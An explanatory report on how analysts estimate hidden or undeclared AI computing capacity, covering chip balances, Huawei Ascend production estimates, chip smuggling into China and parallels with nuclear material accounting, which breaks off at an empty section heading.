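# Estimating and tracking hidden AI computing capacity

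## What undeclared compute is and who looks for it

Undeclared compute, also called dark compute, is AI computing capacity that a state or company has not reported to those entitled to know about it. The concern is modeled on arms control. If governments one day agree to limit the development of advanced AI, a government that signs could hide some of its hardware and use it for a covert project to develop AI. Intelligence agencies and outside researchers would then have to estimate how much it was hiding. Some outside researchers have already started on the easier task of estimating each country's total compute.

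They count AI chips, which are processors built for training large AI models (fitting them to data) or for running them afterwards, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. An AI project also needs data, code and skilled people. Code fits on a memory stick, but chips are much harder to hide because a large project needs thousands of them and few companies make them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, builds its world count from the sales of just five vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI puts the power demand of the world's stock at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

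### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is its number of FLOP per second. An exaflops is a billion billion operations per second, and a petaflops is a thousandth of that.

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how much computation it requires and how long it lasts. In 2024 the largest training runs took about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a figure cited in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia rates an H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips reach 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, so a covert project of this size could not be hidden in a small room. A run ten times larger needs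 ten times the chips or ten times as long.

Since chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the capacity of one H100. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. Epoch AI uses the same method. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the conversion ignores memory size, memory bandwidth and software, which greatly affect what a chip can do.

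The hidden fraction is undeclared compute divided by a total, which has to be stated each time. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e is 5 percent of a national stock of 2 million, but less than 1 percent of the world stock, which Epoch AI put above 15 million in January 2026. These totals also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025, so a fraction based on last year's total may be badly off.

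### Three different problems

A state could cheat on an AI agreement by using chips it never reported, running unreported work on reported chips, or getting chips from a secret factory. People often confuse these methods, but detecting each one requires different evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, uses "declared" to mean self-reported. It separates the task of checking that the use of known AI data centers is fully accounted for from the task of checking that there are no hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could support a violation. Wasil and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers.

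Estimating hidden capacity means finding unreported chips and unreported factories. It is a separate field from monitoring reported chips, where inspectors already know the location of the data center and use equipment to detect misuse. The monitoring proposals that Baker and colleagues review include power meters, network cable taps and logs kept by the chips, none of which help with a data center that nobody has found.

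Secret chip factories need separate treatment because the chip balance, the basic accounting tool, misses their output. The balance is the number of chips made or imported, minus those retired and those located. The remainder is unaccounted for but not necessarily hidden, since some chips may be in warehouses and others may never have existed if analysts overestimated the total. Chips that a state diverts from a known factory show up in the remainder, but chips it makes in a secret factory do not, because they were never counted in the total.

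Hardly anyone is currently entitled to a declaration of computing capacity, and no international agreement in force requires states to declare their AI chips. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, was still recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. "Undeclared" therefore mostly describes violations of rules that don't exist yet. The term already has some meaning under national law, as with chips smuggled past US export controls, but most current estimates try to establish a country's total stock so that a later declaration could be checked against it.

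### The 1,882 exaflops

Those totals are easy to misread, as a 2026 case shows. On April 21, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The South China Morning Post compared this with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and found the ministry's figure more than 6,000 times larger than China's total on the list. Its story, which The Star also ran as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of compute.

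The headline is wrong, or at least it is a claim about supercomputer rankings. Part of the gap comes from precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. The Top500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, which chips process far faster. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion at 16 bits. The newspaper itself estimated that 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard, so precision accounts for a factor of 8 to 16.

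The remaining factor of roughly 400 to 700 comes from what the list includes. The Top500 ranks individual machines whose owners choose to submit results, and does not try to count commercial AI data centers. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, told the newspaper in 2023 that Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best machines.

In June 2026, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen entered the list at number one. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, about seven times the combined speed of all the listed Chinese machines in April. This one submission cut the ratio from 6,000 to around 750. The list had been missing a large machine, but not a store of AI chips. LineShine ran only 3.6 times faster when tested at lower precision, which suggests that it uses ordinary processors. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China in its November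 edition.

The ministry's number is more useful when converted to H100e, which requires knowing the precision. The Star's text refers only to a format designed for AI. A week later, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave the figure as 1.88 million petaflops in FP16, which is 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by 989 trillion gives about 1.9 million H100e. The result would be half that if the figure were in 8-bit arithmetic, and 28 million if it were in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit reading was never plausible, because 28 million is well above Epoch AI's January count for the entire world.

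The same trap lies in the Chinese figures over time.

| Date of count | Official figure (exaflops) | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 91,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

An article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) credits the 90 exaflops figure to the ministry, and People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* credits the 788 figure to the same ministry. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China's AI capacity grew almost ninefold in six months and then only about threefold in the following fifteen. A change of unit is a far more likely explanation than an unnoticed building boom, though neither source states the numerical precision. The later entries are more consistent with each other. Global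 Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the end-2025 figure, which is from the National Data Administration. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, in Russian, reports the newest, which is from a research center for the information industry.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents (H100e), about a third of China's total compute through 2025. That implies a total near 2 million H100e, close to the official figure for that date, which converts to 1.6 million. The difference of 400,000 is not a reliable estimate of hidden compute, because Epoch AI's range for the smuggled part alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows which chips the official total includes.

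Beijing's own view of its stock may be incomplete too. CGTN reported that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops, about 72 percent of the total. Officials count the rest, roughly 500,000 H100e, but it is not connected to the platform. A declaration based on such data could be far off even if nobody lied.

### What agencies have said in public

States can search for foreign compute using national technical means, such as satellites, intercepts and other tools that a state operates without the other side's cooperation. Each method has a detection threshold, the size below which analysts can't expect it to find a site. A treaty could add challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspected undeclared sites. How well intelligence agencies do with their current methods is almost entirely secret.

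The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes a threat assessment each year. In the AI section of the March 2026 edition, ODNI (2026) called China the most capable competitor and noted that few regions make advanced chips, but gave no count of Chinese chips or data centers. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), then the director, repeated the judgment about China to senators, also without a figure. The same assessment does give figures for other threats, including more than 3,000 missiles that threaten the US homeland and between 15,000 and 28,000 al-Qaeda members. The public text doesn't show whether the agencies lack a chip estimate they trust or prefer not to reveal one.

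Congress is a little more informative. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains that year's intelligence law, and the AI sections in its table of contents concern the agencies' own use of AI. But Congress also gives the agencies instructions outside public law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a classified annex. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its bill for the following year had a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race", but the committee writes and debates most of that bill behind closed doors, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Unpublished text of this kind could already include an order to count Chinese chips.

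The clearest public request for a count is the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026. The bill would require the executive branch to report to Congress within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years. The report would cover China's aggregate AI computing capacity, the holdings of its five most capable entities, and the locations, energy capacity and computing capacity of its data centers. It would also cover the number of AI chips that Chinese designers produced in the past year, the factories that made them, and those factories' monthly capacity and yield. These are nearly all the inputs to a chip balance. A June amendment in the U.S. House (2026) uses much of the same wording on chip production. The Senate bill suggests that Congress receives no regular report of this kind, although its sponsors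 may want to require by law what agencies already do.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memo that tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard American models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Executive direction on the public record focuses on these goals rather than on finding undeclared compute.

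IFP has made the most direct public case for a dedicated effort to find undeclared compute. Its August 2026 report recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". It argues that verification equipment inside declared data centers is of little use unless each party is highly confident that the other has no large unreported ones. Governments may also reach a deal before that equipment is ready, and the agencies would then have to do most of the verification. IFP compares the task to tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, in support of international inspectors. It suggests using human sources, intercepts, satellite and infrared imagery, and chip accounting.

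IFP evidently believes that present coverage falls short, since it advises an agency to develop this capability. A companion recommendation calls for a single organization for Chinese technology targets, with shared leadership and computer systems, and for analysts across the agencies to have access to all the raw intelligence on those targets. This suggests that IFP thinks the evidence is now held in separate places. However, IFP is judging classified work from the outside. ChinaTalk, which published its own estimate, could only express the hope that the United States "secretly maintains a credible estimate".

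## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

Analysts can look for undeclared compute by searching for data centers or by counting chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer counting chips, because few companies make them, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, any of which could escape notice. Scher and Thiergart's plan assumes a treaty under which inspectors locate the existing chips once and then keep track of them. Without a treaty, analysts have to estimate that initial count from factory output and trade.

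### The chip balance

The calculation works like a warehouse inventory, with every term in H100e:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − failed and retired − located

The analyst picks a country and a period, then estimates the country's stock of chips on the first day of the period. Imports include smuggled chips, and a chip counts as located only if the analyst can confirm where it is.

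A positive remainder does not prove that chips are hidden. A negative remainder means that the state declared more chips than the analyst thought it owned. The analyst's total is therefore too low, and the state could still hold chips beyond its declaration.

Even legal imports, which should be the easiest term to estimate, can be miscounted. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told a House hearing that only a very small number of Nvidia's H200 chips had shipped, according to 聯合新聞網's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* (in Chinese). An analyst who counted approvals as arrivals could have overcounted imports by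 several hundred thousand chips.

### Where production figures come from

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that feed data to the logic. A factory prints logic dies on round silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins them to the memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. The scarcer part therefore sets the limit:

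910Cs = the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield

Yield is the share of items that work.

To estimate a factory's wafer output, analysts start with its equipment. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Not all of that capacity is for AI chips, because SMIC makes phone processors on the same kind of process. SMIC also isn't Huawei's only source of capacity, since Huawei is building its own factories.

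Yield adds a bigger uncertainty, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone dies working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies working. At that density, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the 400-square-millimeter dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. A wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller, so at two dies per chip it would supply about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers but not the product could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. The 70 percent figure is illustrative, and SMIC's real yields may differ.

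Memory gives a much tighter estimate. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could produce enough logic dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but that the available memory would limit Huawei's output to 805,000 chips, even with foreign dies added. The gap was wider for 2026, when logic capacity would support more than 5 million 910Cs but CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000. An estimate based on wafers alone would therefore have been at least 17 times too high.

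The memory figure is an upper limit, since packaging or logic could run short first. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of chips survive packaging. Industry sources gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a slightly lower figure of roughly 75 percent, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

Assumptions about timing affect estimates more when production is growing quickly. JP Morgan estimates that it takes around eight months to go from starting a wafer to packaging a finished Ascend, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, and assumes that CXMT reaches its published capacity figures only at the end of each year. These two assumptions together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

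Sales revenue provides a check on production estimates. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to the same Tom's Hardware report. That is $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI considers reasonable for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. Either most of the chips sell for much less than $20,000, or Huawei is selling fewer than 1.5 million.

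Customers' plans can also expose a poor estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 in 2026. The plan would take at least half of that year's output, which is possible, but it is more believable if deliveries run into 2027.

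### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

US officials' public figures for Huawei have varied widely. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later, an estimate that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026 reportedly contributed to the White House decision to allow H200 sales to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) disputed that estimate in a December letter and asked for the analysis behind it. Outside estimates mostly fall between these two figures.

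| Year | Source | Ascend chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler, Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with foreign dies |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Production, including chips with foreign dies |
| 2026 | US officials' reported estimate | "a few million" | 910C capacity |
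| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All Ascends, equal to 880,000 H100e |

Part of the gap for 2025 comes from what officials were counting. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as the number Huawei could manufacture "indigenously", which would leave out chips built around foreign dies. But at the hearing, Kessler put Huawei's "Ascend chip production capacity" at or below 200,000, and the quotation in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* doesn't limit that figure to indigenous production. The narrower definition also doesn't explain the whole gap, because Patel and colleagues considered the official number significantly wrong and thought SMIC alone could make dies for well over a million chips.

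A count of shipments supports the higher figure. Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese outlet Guancha, reported that Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025. The three figures are within 12,000 of each other, but they may not be independent. Epoch AI takes its data on memory wafers from SemiAnalysis, and the origin of Guancha's numbers is unclear.

In the same shipment count, other Chinese designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000 chips, together shipped roughly as many units as Huawei. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 percent of the computing capacity that Chinese designers produce, so the other designers' chips are weaker on average. A national balance still has to include their 20 percent.

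The 2026 estimates differ mainly because of memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to fall short of a million chips once its foreign HBM ran out. They mentioned slower types of memory as an alternative but thought them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses such memory and handles the part of running a model where memory speed matters least. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 of these, and the remaining 750,000 are in line with the earlier forecast. Estimating production from HBM supply was sound for chips that use HBM, but it failed when Huawei changed the chip. Epoch AI instead based its 950PR figure on a reported shipping target.

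People also confuse dies with chips. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to Bloomberg reporting in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. The same report implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues give. Counting dies as chips would double the figure, but nothing published shows that this caused the discrepancy.

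Some estimates use a different unit. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. Epoch AI rates a B300 at 6.75 times an Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. By that ratio, the range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million than the unconverted range is.

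### The TSMC dies

Many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips came from Taiwan. TSMC sold about $500 million worth of wafers to Sophgo, a Chinese intermediary for Huawei, according to Epoch AI. The sales got around US export controls. RAND researcher Lennart Heim concluded that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and likely ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million dies. US government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

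If 75 percent of chips survive packaging, 2 million dies make 750,000 910Cs, while 2.9 million make almost 1.1 million. At about 0.8 H100e per chip, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's totals, the two counts differ by around 270,000 H100e. This uncertainty concerns a single supplier, which US authorities were investigating.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, confirmed that TSMC made the dies in several 910C samples and also found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples can prove that foreign dies were used, but they can't show how many chips contain them.

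Analysts who counted only Chinese wafers would have missed all these chips, but a memory count would have included them, because each 910C needs eight memory stacks wherever its logic is made. Analysts therefore have good reason to run the calculation separately for each part and investigate when the results differ.

### Why the remainder is so uncertain

Suppose an analyst draws up the following balance for a country. The numbers are invented, but the errors are small compared with the disagreements over Huawei.

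| Item | H100e | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 | ±150,000 |
| Plus production | 900,000 | ±150,000 |
| Plus legal imports | 600,000 | ±20,000 |
| Plus smuggled imports | 400,000 | ±200,000 |
| Minus failed and retired | 100,000 | ±50,000 |
| Expected stock | 3,000,000 | ±300,000 |
| Minus declared and located | 2,900,000 | none |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | ±300,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 300,000, or 10 percent of the stock. Subtracting the declared chips removes nearly all of the total but leaves this error unchanged, so the remainder could be anything from minus 200,000 to plus 400,000. That range is consistent with a state hiding nothing or hiding 100,000 H100e, about 3 percent of its national stock. Under the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that many chips could complete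 a run about thirty times larger in 90 days.

If the range of ±300,000 holds the true value nine times out of ten, an honest state would still produce a remainder of 100,000 or more about 29 percent of the time. To falsely accuse an honest state no more than one time in twenty, the analyst should raise the alarm only when the remainder exceeds 300,000. A state hiding exactly 300,000 would then escape detection half the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the hidden stock would have to reach 600,000 H100e, or 20 percent of the total. To detect 100,000 with the same confidence, the analyst would need to know the expected stock to within 1.7 percent.

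Better data on one term reduces the overall error only modestly. In the example, halving the error on production lowers the overall error from about 300,000 to 270,000, and halving the error on smuggled imports lowers it to 240,000.

More years of data may not help either, because an analyst who misjudges SMIC's yield will probably misjudge it in the same direction every year. If a country makes 600,000 H100e a year and each year's estimate is off by 10 percent in the same direction, the five-year total of 3 million is also off by 10 percent. If the yearly errors were independent, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, and the total would be accurate to within 4.5 percent.

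### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. They compare the amount of plutonium or uranium in a plant's records with the amount they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, explains that the two amounts never match exactly at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium. The difference matters when it approaches 8 kilograms, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as a "significant quantity" of plutonium.

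At Japan's Tokai plant the shortfall reached 206 kilograms, about 3 percent of the 6,890 kilograms extracted since 1977 and enough for 25 bombs, Dawn reported in 2003. A Japanese official blamed mostly poor measurement and miscalculation. The IAEA agreed that past measurements were wrong and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The balance alone could not have justified that confidence, but the IAEA had also collected its own verification data, which it expected the corrected amounts to match.

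Sometimes the missing material is found. In 1994 Japanese officials acknowledged that 154 pounds (about 70 kilograms) of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 sealed work cabinets on a fuel production line, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). In other cases the authorities accept the gap. Britain's Sellafield plant could not account for nearly 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of plutonium, an amount the UK Atomic Energy Authority called "within international standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

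This problem gets worse as plants get larger. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tons of plutonium a year, the capacity given in the *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials*. An error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA's goal is still to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, according to *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, although the agency no longer applies that goal everywhere. At Rokkasho, one significant quantity is 0.1 percent of a year's output.

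Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because people can count them one by one. Plutonium sticks to pipes and its measured weight drifts, so even an honest operator's records don't match the actual stock. An honest chipmaker could account for almost every chip. The error in a chip balance comes mainly from outsiders not having the chipmaker's records, and access to them would reduce it far more than better guesses about yield.

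Inspectors can still learn little about unknown plants from a good balance at known ones. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that an early inspection system built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

### Stockpiled parts, scrap and graphics cards

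Stored parts distort a balance because they have not yet been built into chips. According to Patel and colleagues, China bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement. An analyst who counted those stacks as chips in the year of purchase would have counted them too early, while one who ignored them could not have explained Huawei's 2025 output.

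Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei has left. The 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent, or 166 million. Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 contained about 97 million gigabytes, so it used around 122 million after allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 45 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei got 90 percent of the stacks, the estimate rises to 410,000 chips, and at 70 percent it falls to 150,000. A ten-point change in Huawei's assumed share therefore changes the estimate by 130,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100e, which is as much as the entire remainder in the example above.

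Teardowns can reveal a stockpile, since old memory in a new chip indicates that the maker is using stored parts. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with non-functional chips that carried usable HBM. Anyone counting chips at the border would have included these chips, then counted their memory again once it was inside a working Ascend. Suppliers' financial accounts can also help. Both distributors publish monthly revenue, and analysts noticed sharp increases. Epoch AI converts the excess revenue into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative.

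Miscounting scrapped chips can make an honest state look suspicious or let a dishonest one hide capacity. If 3 percent of a stock of 3 million H100e fails each year, an analyst who forgets to subtract failures will find about 260,000 H100e apparently missing after three years and may suspect an honest state. If a state reports a failure rate of 6 percent a year when the true rate is 3, it leaves 90,000 working H100e out of its accounts annually. The best check is to compare operators that run the same chip under similar loads. They should report similar failure rates and order replacements at a matching pace. Serial numbers and the failed chips themselves would provide firmer evidence, where inspectors have access to them.

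Whether graphics cards count as AI chips is a matter of definition. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as Huawei's 950PR, according to Epoch AI. Epoch would not be surprised if American AI companies were using the card to run models. If the 950PR counts as half an H100e, so should the RTX Pro 6000, which would make 200,000 of the cards equal to 100,000 H100e. But the card contains no HBM, so an analyst who tracks only that memory will not count it. Baker considers inspecting AI chips feasible only if ordinary commercial chips do not offer a loophole.

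Gaming cards are even harder to classify because most of them do go to gamers. Signs of another use would include bulk orders from companies with no graphics business, retail shortages that household sales can't explain, and cards rebuilt to fit server racks. The analyst also has to apply one definition of which chips to count throughout. If the estimated stock includes graphics cards and the state's declaration leaves them out, the balance will show a large remainder even if both sides counted correctly.

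## Estimating how many chips were smuggled into China

Smuggled imports were the largest source of error in the example balance, and they are also the hidden part of China's stock that outsiders have studied most closely. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have used indictments, press investigations and online advertisements to estimate how many chips arrived anyway.

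Smugglers hide these chips from the US government, but not necessarily from China's. Receiving restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*, so sellers there advertise on social media and some owners use the chips as collateral for loans. A government breaking a treaty would have good reason to hide such traces, so outsiders probably see a larger share of smuggling than they would of a covert government project.

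### The documented cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that capacity, and the other ten total about 28,000 H100e.

The largest case, at 141,000 H100e, involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment gives a dollar figure only for servers that arrived in April and May 2025 ($510 million), but it also alleges that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went there.

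The second figure, 111,000 H100e, comes from a chip balance for one company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

The number of smuggled chips could therefore be lower than the documented total. That total would be only about 100,000 H100e if it included half of the Supermicro servers, none of the Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases.

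The smaller cases also show that a scheme's dollar value is a poor guide to how many chips reached China. The owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, confessed to smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. At $25,000 a chip, the price in two other cases on the list, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal.

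### From cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from the documented cases:

Smuggled total = documented chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two large cases lowers the documented total from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI then discounts the reports by about 20 percent for inaccuracy, which leaves roughly 150,000. It assumes that about 25 percent of smuggling has been reported, which implies a total of around 600,000. In its own calculation, Epoch AI draws each input at random many times and gets a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

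The resale estimate starts from the Chinese black market:

Smuggled total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 but spoke to only 25, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and the rest go directly to users. Over the two years together, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

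Epoch AI averages the two sets of random draws, with more weight on diversion, to get its published median of 660,000 and range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end of this range is higher than the lower end of either estimate by itself, because a very low draw from one method is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other.

Averaging in this way makes sense if the two methods have unrelated errors, but they share some evidence. Both use five of the twelve cases, and the Financial Times' finding that at least $1 billion worth of chips reached China in three months of 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers. If one method is better than the other and nobody knows which, the range should run from roughly 200,000 to 2 million. Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 is too strong even by its own estimate, which gives a one in twenty chance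 that the total is below 290,000.

### A third of China's compute, 3 percent of the world's

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total but only about 3 percent of the world's. If China left all these chips out of a declaration, it would omit about a third of its computing capacity. But the chips would provide only about as much capacity as one large American developer, xAI, had at the time. They would also be scattered among many owners, which would make them less useful for a single training run.

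Neither percentage is precise. A share of 3 percent implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e, but the share would be 4.4 percent using Epoch AI's January count of 15 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, about 2.8 million H100e, includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Using that estimate lowers the smuggled share of China's total to 24 percent. Epoch AI excludes remote use because US rules generally allowed it.

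The national share also counts smuggled chips in both the numerator and the denominator. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.1 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Adding 290,000 smuggled H100e makes the smuggled share 20 percent, while adding 1.6 million makes it 59 percent. A more than fivefold increase in the smuggling estimate therefore only triples the share.

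### The estimate by the Center for a New American Security

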